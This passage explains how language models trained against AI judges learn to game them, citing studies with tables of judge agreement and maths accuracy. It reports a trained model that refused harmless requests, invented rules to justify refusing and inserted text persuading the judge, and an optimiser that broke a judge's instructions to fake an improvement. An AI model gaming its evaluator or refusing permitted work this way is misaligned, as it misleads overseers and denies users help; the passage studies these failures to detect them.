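Outside such experiments, developers have no gold model, but they can keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the result. This works if the second judge doesn't overrate the same answers as the training judge.

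*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both the judges used for training and the larger model used to check the results. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used each judge to train language models, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, measured on a fixed sample of answers before the judges were used to train any language models.

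| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 0.90 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.85 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
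| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

All of these judges eventually gave the models they trained nearly the highest possible scores. In the first three cases, gpt-oss-120b exposed the problem. The judge with the highest agreement on the fixed sample was among them, so agreement didn't predict which judges would have this problem.

The last two cases only look like successes. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama model trained with the 4B judge and found that the Llama model consistently refused harmless requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and added text assuring the judge that refusing was right. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

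It wasn't fully independent, because its labels and reasoning had shaped the training judge. GPT-4.1 had no such connection, but the answers misled it too. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, it preferred the Llama model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. On the benchmark's difficult technical and practical prompts, where the opponent is OpenAI's o3-mini, the Llama model scored only 39%. But another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 86% on those prompts, again by manipulating the judge. Newer judges may resist these tricks, but further training could produce others.

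The researchers ran no study with human raters. Refusing to write a harmless essay is clearly unhelpful even without such a study, but someone reading quickly could miss a subtler decline.

### What an answer key reveals

Maths problems allow a more reliable check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school maths problems, using as the reward the verdicts of judges that couldn't see the correct answers. For the smaller of the two models, with 0.5 billion parameters, these are some of the results on 200 new problems:

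| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The accepted errors were often fluent. In one answer, the larger model did every step correctly until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge accepted the answer.

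The 0.5B model's accuracy stayed at 32% when it was trained with the answer key instead of the judges' verdicts, so the verdicts caused the steep falls. But the lack of improvement under the Qwen 7B judge may not be due to that judge, since the answer key didn't clearly improve accuracy either. For the larger 1.5B model, the answer key raised accuracy by about 5 points, while none of the judges clearly improved it.

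Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model. But even the best judge became much less reliable. Wang set its threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, the share of the 0.5B model's wrong answers it accepted rose from 16% before training to 47% late in training, an increase that an audit before training would have missed.

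### Asking people after training

Few experiments train a model on one judge, test it with another and then have people compare the outputs. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generation, did all three. Its training reward measured whether the text in an image matched the prompt, and separate evaluators scored the trained model. The human comparison covered only 30 prompts, and one of the researchers was the sole annotator. A preference rate from 30 prompts has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, before allowing for ties or the annotator's stake in the result.

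In the agent study described earlier, Lumer and colleagues rescored the results with Claude and had a person check some citations, but did not ask people whether they preferred the new reports.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o in place of human evaluators, because people are expensive and can't provide scores quickly enough during training. *RePO* (2025) uses GPT-4's win rates in place of a gold model and finds the familiar pattern, in which they rise and then fall. Judges held back from training can therefore detect some declines, but without human votes nobody knows how many they miss.

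A developer can check more directly by collecting new labels on the trained model's own answers. Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels for each new system. The developer compares the average label with the average of the judge's corrected scores, and stops relying on those scores if the two differ significantly. In their test, the correction worked for three systems but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their labels came from GPT-5, so the check could not catch errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge. Catching those errors would require labels from people.

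### How a held-back judge joins the loop

A judge is no longer held out once its verdicts influence which model the developer keeps, even if no training run uses them as a reward. Choosing among trained models by the judge's scores is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of answers.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and people like all of them exactly as much as the old one. A held-back judge compares each version with the old model on 200 prompts. Chance alone gives each win rate a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 win rates will be nearly 57% on average, although every version's true rate is 50%.

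New prompts would correct that error, but not a bias in the judge. Suppose the versions also differ in style, and the judge's bias toward some styles adds variation to their win rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner's expected score is then about 59%. People would still have no preference between the versions, but the same judge would give the winner nearly 54% on new prompts because the developer has partly selected for the style the judge overrates.

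*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that automatically rewrite prompts for tasks such as contract review. One model proposes a change and another grades it. If the grader rejects the change, the first model gets the objections, a record of its earlier attempts and up to two more tries. Wahi warns that such a loop can converge on what the grader accepts instead of what the task requires.

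Optimisation can also exploit the rules for handling a judge's output. In an early version of Wahi's system, one model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's grading guide with placeholder text. The judge's output became unreadable, so the program recorded every rating as a 3. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. The failure would have been obvious if the program had counted unreadable output as an abstention and reported coverage.

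A developer can limit these problems by using one judge for everyday decisions and another only once, on new prompts, after choosing the final model. If the developer then changes the model because of a disappointing result, the second judge has influenced the choice too, and the next final test needs a different judge or new human labels. A different judge may not be enough, since models from separate developers share many errors. Likewise, a developer who keeps choosing versions by the votes of the same few people will eventually fit the model to those people's tastes.
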